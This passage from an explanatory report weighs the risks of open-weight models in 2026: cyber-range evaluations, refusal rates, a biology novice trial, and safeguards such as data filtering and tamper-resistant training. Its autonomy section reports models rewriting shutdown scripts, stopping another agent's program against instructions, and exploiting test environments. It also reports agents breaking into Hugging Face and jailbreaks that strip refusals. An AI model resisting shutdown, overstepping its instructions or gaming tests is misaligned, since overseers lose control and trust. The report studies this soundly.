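The second kind, a cyber range, is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

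The table combines AISI's results with CAISI's for GLM-5.2.

| Open model | Test | Similar closed model | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
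| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's lag in cyber skills. The range results are weaker evidence, because AISI has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" until step 11 and then stalled, and AISI cannot tell whether it lacked a hacking skill or could not sustain such a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

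AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against applying its figures to other abilities. Overall lags can be longer. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Developers' own results are a poor substitute for outside tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on several benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's technical report, including one on hacking.

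The lag gives defenders time to use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would catch up between August and November 2026, but AISI says its results do not predict whether later open models will repeat these jumps.

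AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open model Moonshot AI released in July, on 41 exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench. K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, whereas the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 flaws. But the test came only three months after the April jumps, so the result is compatible with a lag of four to seven months.

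Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to do this by having it practise in controlled environments. An open developer can therefore deliberately narrow the gap, and a lag measured on earlier models may not apply to models trained this way.

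### Why reasoning and tool use matter more than recall

An attack on a particular network takes a sequence of actions, and each one depends on what the last one revealed. The attacker has to read error messages, drop approaches that fail and remember which passwords open which machines. A model that could only recall facts about hacking would help an attacker little more than a search engine does, since descriptions of known flaws are public.

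A calculation shows how much recovering from mistakes is worth. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right in a 32-step attack like "The Last Ones". If one mistake ends the attack, the chance of finishing is

$$0.9^{32} \approx 3\%$$

If the model notices each failure and can retry that step once, its chance of passing a step rises to $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$, and its chance of finishing rises to $0.99^{32}$, or about 72%, even though it knows no more about hacking than before. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a second attempt may repeat the first mistake and a failed step can alert a defender, but small gains in reliability still matter on long tasks. Backtracking, which researchers found to be common in models distilled from R1, makes this kind of recovery possible.

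GLM-5.2 has shown some of this ability. The security company Irregular ran the model on its own hardware and tested it on self-contained tasks and longer attack scenarios. According to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did best on the self-contained tasks, and solved three that required several steps of exploitation and a new approach after the first failed.

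The software around a model also affects its results. In a test by the security company Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, the most of any open-weight model, while Claude Opus solved 35 using Graphistry's own agent software. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* presents this as a sign that tools can change the outcome, though the two results also come from different models. Anyone who holds the weights can keep improving the tools, so a model may later score higher than it did at release.

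Agents that make many attempts use a lot of tokens, but open models are cheap to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro. Extra attempts help with a step the model passes occasionally, but are of little use on one it can never pass.

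### What attackers can already get

Someone planning an attack might not need an open model if closed services would help, so an open model's value to that person depends partly on how often those services refuse. Recent open models rarely refuse requests that are not openly malicious.

SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both legitimate and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these subjects.

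This fits CAISI's results for the same model, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-writing tasks that stated no motive. An attacker who leaves out the motive can therefore use the model without first removing its refusals.

The same seems to hold for other open models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks without objecting. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mostly those that involved working out how a program functions, but the testers overcame these refusals by asking a few more times.

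Closed models, the baseline for judging an open release, can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running on OpenAI's closed models. But that attack began inside OpenAI's own evaluation. A customer who tried the same thing through a hosted service would face filters and might lose the account, and an open release removes these obstacles.

The baseline also includes the open models people already have. In November 2026, Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas examined. The model can help a user find and exploit security flaws, but it can't complete an attack on a live target by itself. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia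 AI designed and interpreted the tests and says DeepSeek had no power to change the findings.

In terms of marginal risk, a model in this position adds little to the most an attacker can do, but it may still widen access if it is cheaper or easier to run than competing models. Concordia AI itself stresses that a less capable model is not necessarily safer in use, because safeguards also matter. The model's safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 under jailbreaks that adapted to its defences.

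OpenAI made a similar judgment about gpt-oss, though its researchers acknowledged that small additions can accumulate over a series of releases. If six successive releases each raise the expected harm by 10%, which any one developer might call small, the total rises by 77%.

### Documented misuse

There is little public evidence of serious harm from open reasoning models. *The problem with DeepSeek*, a December 2025 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, criticises DeepSeek for publishing no safety tests with V3.2. It acknowledges that there were few concrete examples of people causing serious harm with the company's models, though it mentions that some cyberattacks had been reported. The only support for the pro-ISIS chat-room member's claim about researching explosives is that person's word.

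The harm from open image generators, an older kind of model, is better documented. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer notes that the model still circulates widely, although its hosts eventually withdrew it. The case shows that withdrawing an open model comes too late to stop its spread. It is weak evidence about reasoning models, though, because making an illegal image requires only the model, whereas a cyberattack or a weapon also requires a target, materials or skills.

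Few cases of harm are known, but this is weaker evidence of safety for open models than it would be for closed ones. The provider of a closed model can search its logs for abuse and publish what it finds. When an attacker runs a model on a private machine, the victim usually sees only the attack, and an exploit written by a model may look the same as one written by a person. The known cases do suggest that R1's release was not followed by a large number of obvious, large-scale attacks in its first year. There may still have been many small ones, and the record doesn't show what the stronger models of 2026 have made possible.

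### Biological and chemical weapons

Written tests suggest that models could help with some laboratory work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with PhDs on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. This finding isn't specific to open models. OpenAI's modified gpt-oss still scored below experts on troubleshooting in August 2025.

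Open models have improved, and DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro exceeds human scores on some of the biology benchmarks that Concordia AI used. Concordia AI concludes that the model may lower the knowledge barrier for tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work and interpreting DNA and protein sequences. The model also has extensive knowledge of chemistry, but it was not the strongest model tested on advanced chemical reasoning or hazardous compounds.

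Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether novices with a language model could succeed at laboratory work, which benchmark scores can't measure. Some of the 153 novices had access to language models while they worked. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, a difference of one person. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points in favour of the group without models to six in favour of the group with them. The data are therefore compatible with models making no difference, modestly hindering people, or nearly doubling the success rate, from 6.6% to about 12%.

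The result still shows that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. Good advice does not give someone steady hands or the habit of keeping samples uncontaminated, and a model given only a typed description may be unable to identify what went wrong. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not settle how much later ones could help. By April 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5, the leading closed model of August 2025, on Epoch AI's general index. The trial is therefore most informative about open models up to roughly the spring of 2026, and less so about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It also tested novices, and someone with laboratory training but no experience of dangerous pathogens might benefit more because they could carry out the advice.

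Defenders probably gain less in biology than in software. A programmer can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to every user, but there is no equivalent for the human body, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. In the formula above, $d$ is therefore likely to be small, and $L$ could be enormous, so a small increase in an attack's chance of success would matter more here than in hacking.

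### Autonomous behaviour

An open model could also cause harm that its user did not ask for. Concordia AI tested what DeepSeek's V4 Pro did when it faced shutdown. Without additional guardrails, the model rewrote the shutdown script, the program meant to switch it off, in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were added. The 40% figure better indicates how a downloaded copy would behave, unless whoever runs it adds protections.

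A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, had a similar result with a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which it tested in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere.

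The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model had no fixed aim of staying switched on. Fangcun's researchers write that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". RL on long tasks could plausibly produce this drive, because a model that stops halfway earns no reward for completion. An honest user can largely avoid the problem by adding one sentence to the instructions. However, that sentence did not help with the neighbouring agent's program, where the model broke an explicit rule.

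Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on the shutdown benchmark and advises caution in interpreting the result. This could bias the result in either direction. A model might behave better when it detects signs of observation, or it might treat an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle in which disabling the script is the expected move.

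A model that resists shutdown would be a danger beyond the machine it runs on only if it could also copy itself elsewhere, obtain computing power and avoid notice. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods. For now, an agent is more likely to cause harm by damaging its own user's systems or someone else's work while trying to finish a task. V4 Pro also tended to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving problems as intended. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for a similar reason, and they did far more damage because they were far more capable.

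*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a study by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, examined self-replication, hacking, manipulation and deception in frontier models. Its researchers placed models in scenarios where they could escape and looked for behaviour driven by survival or by the spread of copies. They also tested remedies, with uneven success. One reduced the models' effect on people's opinions, as measured by an opinion-shift score, by up to 62% without harming general abilities. Another, reducing the share of misaligned examples, improved honesty only marginally.

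These remedies help only where someone applies them, and a malicious operator of an open model could train it in the opposite direction. V4 Pro is more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuasion on harmful topics, and its covert attempts at manipulation are easier to spot. But Concordia AI found that it was still clearly less likely to avoid such persuasion than the other models it tested.

### How much defenders gain

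The main argument for open weights in security is that defenders can search their own systems for flaws with the same models that attackers use. In separate tests, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier.

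A company that runs the model itself can also keep its code and attack data in-house, as Hugging Face did in its investigation. AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw such a model once it is in use, which matters to a team that has built its procedures around it. A small organisation may also be able to afford to scan all its software with an open model when a closed one would be too expensive. The Shanghai researchers report that RvB, an adversarial method, fixed more vulnerabilities, so the skills that help attackers can also improve repairs.

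What an open model adds to existing tools matters for defenders as well as attackers. Many defenders can already use closed models that are several months ahead of open ones, so they could do some of the same work without the open model. The same release helps an attacker more if closed services would block them. This is the reasoning behind AISI's idea of preparation time, in which defenders get the strongest tools first. The reasoning is weaker for defenders who can't afford those tools, aren't allowed to share their data with them, or have legitimate requests blocked by the filters.

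Defenders also have to do more than find a flaw. They must write a fix, test it and persuade every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that has not been updated. Large companies can often patch their systems quickly, but hospitals and small businesses may run old software for years. A better model does not help them if nobody is available to act on what it finds.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned after the launch of GLM-5.3 that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such warnings may be overstated, citing Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench. OpenAI competes with developers of open models, and the companies that signed July's letter in favour of open weights benefit from them, so neither side's opinion can replace measurements.

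### Evidence that could settle the dispute

For cybersecurity, the most useful experiment would give people of moderate skill a practice network to attack. One group would use a new open model with its refusals removed, another the best earlier open model, and a third a closed model with its usual filters. The difference between the first two groups would estimate how much the new release raises the chance of success, the $b$ in the formula. Other teams would defend the same network with and without the new model, which would give an estimate of $d$. The release would reduce harm only if

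$$d > 1 - \frac{1}{ab}$$

Laboratory experiments cannot measure $a$, the increase in the number of attempts. To measure it, investigators would need to record which models attackers used whenever a seized machine or an attacker's mistake reveals this. Researchers could also compare how quickly attackers exploit newly published vulnerabilities, and how quickly users install patches, before and after a strong open release. If patching speeds up more than attacks do, the argument that open release helps defenders becomes much stronger. Because closed models improve over the same months, researchers would need to compare many releases to separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

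The obvious next step in biology is to repeat the novice trial with more people and a 2026 open model whose refusals have been removed. The trial would need about 320 participants in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. A cheaper design could measure progress on each step instead of whether participants complete the whole sequence, and could include people with some laboratory training.

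Shutdown tests would be more convincing if the models did not recognise them as tests. Companies that run open models as agents could supply better evidence by recording how often an agent alters its own controls or interferes with other programs during ordinary work.

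## Safeguards built into the weights

A developer can build protection into a model's weights by training the model to decline harmful requests, by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, or by training it to resist later fine-tuning. Refusal training takes little compute and works well against direct requests, but people with the weights can undo it. Data filtering is harder to undo, at least in biology. Training against tampering has mostly failed when outside researchers tested it.

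### Imitating safe reasoning

The simplest way to make a reasoning model safer is supervised fine-tuning on traces that handle harmful requests well. SafeChain and STAR-1, both from 2025, are two widely used public datasets of these traces. STAR-1 has only about 1,000 examples. To make them, Wang and colleagues gave R1 harmful requests and written safety policies, had it reason about the policies, and kept the responses that GPT-4o graded best.

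This takes very little training. Jia and colleagues trained on the STAR-1 examples five times in batches of 256, or about 20 updates of the weights. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, those updates raised the average safety score on AttaQ from 0.37 to 0.76 out of 1. If a developer can add a behaviour in 20 updates, removing it may not take many more.

The same examples helped IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview much less, raising its AttaQ score by only 0.02. Granite had less room to improve because it started from a higher score, but the distilled Qwen model still overtook it. Jia and colleagues suspect that the examples suited the Qwen model because both came from R1. To check, they measured how well each model predicted the STAR-1 text, using the 60% of tokens to which it gave the lowest probability. The Qwen model predicted the text better. This fits their explanation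 but does not prove it, since Granite also has a different internal design. A developer can't assume that safety data made with one model will work on another.

### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with deliberative alignment, a two-stage method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. In the first stage, a reasoning model receives a harmful or borderline request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy, then writes a reasoning trace that applies the policy. A second model, also given the policy, discards poor responses. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn the policy's contents to reproduce the traces.

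In the second stage, RL, a judge model with access to the safety policy scores each answer without seeing the reasoning trace. OpenAI hides the trace from the judge to avoid teaching the model being trained to conceal its intentions, which is also why it did not train the traces of gpt-oss directly.

Leaving the trace out of the safety reward creates a risk for an open model. As earlier sections showed, a trace can contain harmful details even when the answer is a refusal, and anyone who runs the weights can read it. A safety reward that covers the trace could remove some of those details, but it would also make the trace less useful for catching misbehaviour.

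### Rewarding safe responses

Jia and colleagues made the opposite choice and rewarded the whole response, trace included. Their training maximises the average reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{(t,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,\, t+y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the request, $t$ is the trace, $y$ is the answer and $R$ is the score from a learned reward model. They used REINFORCE++, an RL algorithm that, like GRPO, needs no value model. It also clips large changes and penalises drift from the starting model.

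The prompts came from STAR-1, but the model was not given STAR-1's traces. It generated its own responses, and Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored them. The method therefore needs no example traces, although it depends on how well the reward model detects harm.

The table compares this with fine-tuning on SafeChain, STAR-1 and a third set of traces, R2D-R1. It also includes contrastive pivot optimisation (CPO), which trains a model to prefer safe to unsafe reasoning. The two safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The last column is the average score on four reasoning tests: GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, and the 2024 and 2025 AIME.

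| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 54.5 |
| + SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 52.7 |
| + R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 46.5 | 39.6 | 50.6 |
| + CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 52.0 |
| + STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 54.5 |
| + RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 55.9 |
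| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 67.7 |
| + SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 | 64.7 |
| + R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| + CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.5 | 68.3 | 64.9 |
| + STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 | 68.1 |
| + RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 | 68.5 |

RL produced the safest version of both models. Its lead over STAR-1 was small on AttaQ (0.02 or 0.03) and larger on AIR-Bench (0.07). SafeChain left the distilled model as unsafe as before and made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. Jia and colleagues attribute this to noisy data, but the comparison isn't quite even, because they trained on STAR-1 for five passes and on SafeChain and R2D-R1 for only one. Longer training on those two datasets damaged the models' reasoning.

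RL made the models safer by one measure, but it may also have made them too cautious. AIR-Bench counts refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. None of the six benchmarks measured how often the models refused harmless requests.

### The safety tax

Safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, a loss that Huang and colleagues called the "safety tax." In their 2025 paper of that name, they took models that had already learned to reason and trained them to refuse. The models became safer but reasoned less well.

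Jia and colleagues found that the loss in reasoning performance depends on the method. Fine-tuning on R2D-R1 lowered Qwen3-8B's average across four tests by almost 8 points and its score on the 2024 AIME by 14. SafeChain lowered the model's average by 3 points. STAR-1 did not lower the average for either model, although the distilled model lost 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond. Wang and colleagues had themselves reported an average loss of about 1% with STAR-1. With RL, the average rose slightly for both models, but Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points on GPQA Diamond.

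Differences this small are hard to interpret. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the distilled model's gain of 3.2 points after RL amounts to about one more problem solved. It is safer to conclude that RL and STAR-1 both avoided most of the tax than that RL improves mathematical performance.

Jia and colleagues also looked for a reason why RL might do less damage than imitation. They took passages from the distilled model's traces that contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and ran the same passages through each version of the model. At each of these words, they measured the model's uncertainty about the next token as its entropy:

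$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. A choice between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight has 3 bits.

| Version | Harmful requests (AttaQ) | Maths problems (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| After STAR-1 | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| After RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

Both kinds of training made the model more certain on harmful requests. On maths problems, STAR-1 reduced the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, more than RL did. Jia and colleagues think this makes the model explore fewer solutions and explains why imitation harms reasoning. But they measured the lower entropy on AIME, where the STAR-1 model's score did not fall.

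The experiments, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, show that a developer can make a small model refuse more often without making it noticeably worse at maths. They included no targeted attacks, so they don't show whether a determined user could bypass or remove the refusals.

Refusals in much larger models can still be fragile. The research organisation FAR.AI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in November 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple bypass. Retraining is at least as effective, since OpenAI researchers reduced a reasoning model's refusals to almost zero, as described earlier.

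### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights. A developer can prevent the model from learning that knowledge by filtering out the relevant documents before pre-training. Someone who later removes the refusals then has much less to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered the training data with a quick search for listed terms, which flagged documents that might be dangerous, and then used a slower classifier to examine those documents. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents.

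The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to teach them the missing material. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The best methods that work on a finished model had withstood only several hundred steps in outside tests. This comparison somewhat favours filtering, because O'Brien and colleagues tested their own models. O'Brien is also a co-author of the review by Casper and colleagues.

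Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook passage or a scientific paper. This matters more for a reasoning model that can search the web, because it may find the missing text itself. How much protection would then remain is unknown. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model with no grounding in a subject might also search it poorly, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

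O'Brien and colleagues found that some methods that alter a finished model could stop it from using information in the prompt, but a user could remove these defences by modifying the weights and then supply the information.

The results in Deep Ignorance may also not hold for a model as large as R1, which has almost a hundred times as many weights as the models in the study. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filters. They also report that Wallace and colleagues found one filter ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely state in model cards how much data they removed, so it is difficult to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

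A filtering mistake is also expensive to correct, because the developer may discover it only after a long training run and may then have to retrain the model from the start. Filtering is therefore better suited to future models than to existing ones.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a prominent test of filtering in a leading open model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of subject areas. The company announced the model on 24 October 2026 and released the weights on 5 November.

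During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security tasks among the RL problems and to security material in the mid-training data, which a model learns from between pre-training and post-training. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

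Moonshot measured the effect by comparing that version with one trained without the removal. Its internal test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution, making the program run commands of the attacker's choice.

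| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0 |

Colville reports the figure for K3 in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Without filtering, the additional training raised the score by 57.5 points. Filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, leaving the released model 48 points above its predecessor on this test.

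The reduction looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can make up for failures by trying again. If all tasks were equally hard and every attempt independent, the filtered model would solve about 94% of them in five attempts, more than the unfiltered model solves in three. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so matching the unfiltered model would probably take more than five attempts.

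Moonshot's filtering also had a narrower aim than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to keep the targeted knowledge out of the model altogether. Moonshot limited further practice in a skill that the model already had. K3.1 Pro started from K3, and the removal that Maier describes covered only the later stages of training. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot removed cyber data from "the training corpus", which could suggest, incorrectly, that the model had never seen any. K3 already had considerable hacking skill. CAISI reports that it reached an average of step 17 out of 32 on the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" and completed one of ten attempts.

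The published weights allowed the evaluation company Artificial Analysis to test K3.1 Pro independently. Colville reports that the model got the highest score of any open-weight model on the company's cybersecurity tests and refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Like GLM-5.2, K3.1 Pro seems to refuse openly malicious requests but not technical tasks with no stated motive.

Outsiders still cannot verify the 9.5-point reduction. They would need the unfiltered version, or enough of Moonshot's data and computing power to train one.

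According to Maier, Moonshot defends the release by saying that some closed models released at least three months earlier are still stronger, so K3.1 Pro does not extend what attackers can do. Colville notes that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores only three points higher than K3.1 Pro on an important cyber benchmark. Even if Moonshot is right, those closed models have external safeguards that a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro lacks.

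Other Chinese companies have started to limit their models' offensive cyber skills. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. They also cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, which is stronger evidence of actual misuse than the public had a year earlier.

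### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

A developer can remove much of virology from a training set and still produce a good programming assistant. Scientists learn a pathogen's properties from experiments, so someone who has never read about that pathogen can't work them out by reasoning. Virology papers also use distinctive terms, which makes them easier for a filter to find.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. To exploit a flaw, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with unexpected input, write a program and debug it when it fails. Programmers do all of this in their ordinary work. A model that learns to fix a memory error has also learned part of what it needs to exploit one, even if no training document mentions an attack.

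This probably explains why Moonshot's filter had such a limited effect. Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also improved the model's security skills. RL without security tasks never rewards the model for a working exploit, but it still rewards tracing errors through large programs and persisting after a failed attempt. Colville infers that filtering slows the growth of cyber ability but doesn't stop it as long as coding ability keeps improving.

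RL can also restore lost hacking skill more easily than lost laboratory skill, because a program can check an exploit far more quickly than anyone can check a laboratory procedure.

Filtering cyber data also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need to find flaws before they can repair them. Filtering virology data similarly makes it less useful to medical researchers, but far fewer people use a general model for virology than for programming.

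Casper and colleagues find that filtering training data works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, and works poorly for narrow scientific topics. A model may be able to piece together a narrow topic from neighbouring ones that remain in the data. Filtering is also ineffective against simple tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, because a model can learn these from few examples and fine-tuning can easily restore them.

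### Training against tampering

Developers have to filter training data before the model learns from it. Tamper-resistant training tries to give a finished model similar protection, so that an attacker who fine-tunes it on harmful material makes little progress. Some versions protect the model's refusals, and others add unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge the model already has.

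One approach simulates the attack during training. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material as an attacker would, and measures how well the attack worked. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. A simplified version of the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big]$$

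$a(\theta)$ is the weights after an attack $a$ from the set $A$. $L_{\text{harm}}$ is the attacked model's error on harmful tasks, which the developer wants to be high. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is the original model's error on ordinary tasks, which should stay low, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

This takes a lot of compute because every update requires a simulated attack. If each attack takes 50 steps, each update takes at least 50 times as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning. Another weakness is that the model learns to withstand the attacks in $A$, but a real attacker can choose one outside $A$.

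Tamirisa and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024. The same year, Rosati and colleagues proposed another, which adds noise to the model's activations on harmful text so that they hold less information for later fine-tuning to use. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often claim such defences can resist thousands or even tens of thousands of harmful training examples.

Safeguards have performed much worse in studies by Qi and colleagues, Łucki and colleagues, and others, where attackers other than the original developers fine-tuned the protected models. Casper and colleagues report that the most resistant safeguards in such tests withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Ordinary safety training and unlearning methods failed within dozens of steps.

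The two sets of figures are in different units, which makes the drop look larger than it is. Each fine-tuning step usually uses a batch of examples, so at 32 examples per step, 300 steps would cover 9,600 examples, within the range some developers claimed. But the outside tests also found real failures. Qi and colleagues showed that the outcome can depend on the attack's settings, so a defence that holds under one learning rate may fail under another.

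The speed of recovery also shows that many unlearning methods hid the knowledge instead of removing it. A few dozen steps of fine-tuning involve too little text to teach a model a scientific field from scratch, so if the model can then answer questions across the field, most of that knowledge must already have been in its weights. By comparison, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues behaved much more like models that had to learn the subject.

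Defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. If a developer released such a model, it would be safer, but few people would want to use it while they could still download alternatives.

Besides fine-tuning a model, people can tamper with it by deleting some of its weights, rounding them to fewer digits, merging them with another model's, or editing them directly. All of these can weaken safeguards, and Casper and colleagues found that researchers had not yet properly tested tamper-resistant models against them.

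Bengio and colleagues describe careful data filtering as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release" and list reliable unlearning among the research still needed. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider range of attacks and starting during pre-training instead of afterwards. They also discuss teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, but so far this has not generalised reliably, and a false belief in one area can spread to related subjects. They leave open the possibility that later training can never completely remove some kinds of knowledge.

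### How much resistance would be enough

A number of fine-tuning steps means little to someone deciding whether to release a model, because steps are cheap. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The longest attack on the filtered models in Deep Ignorance therefore required about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8) \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

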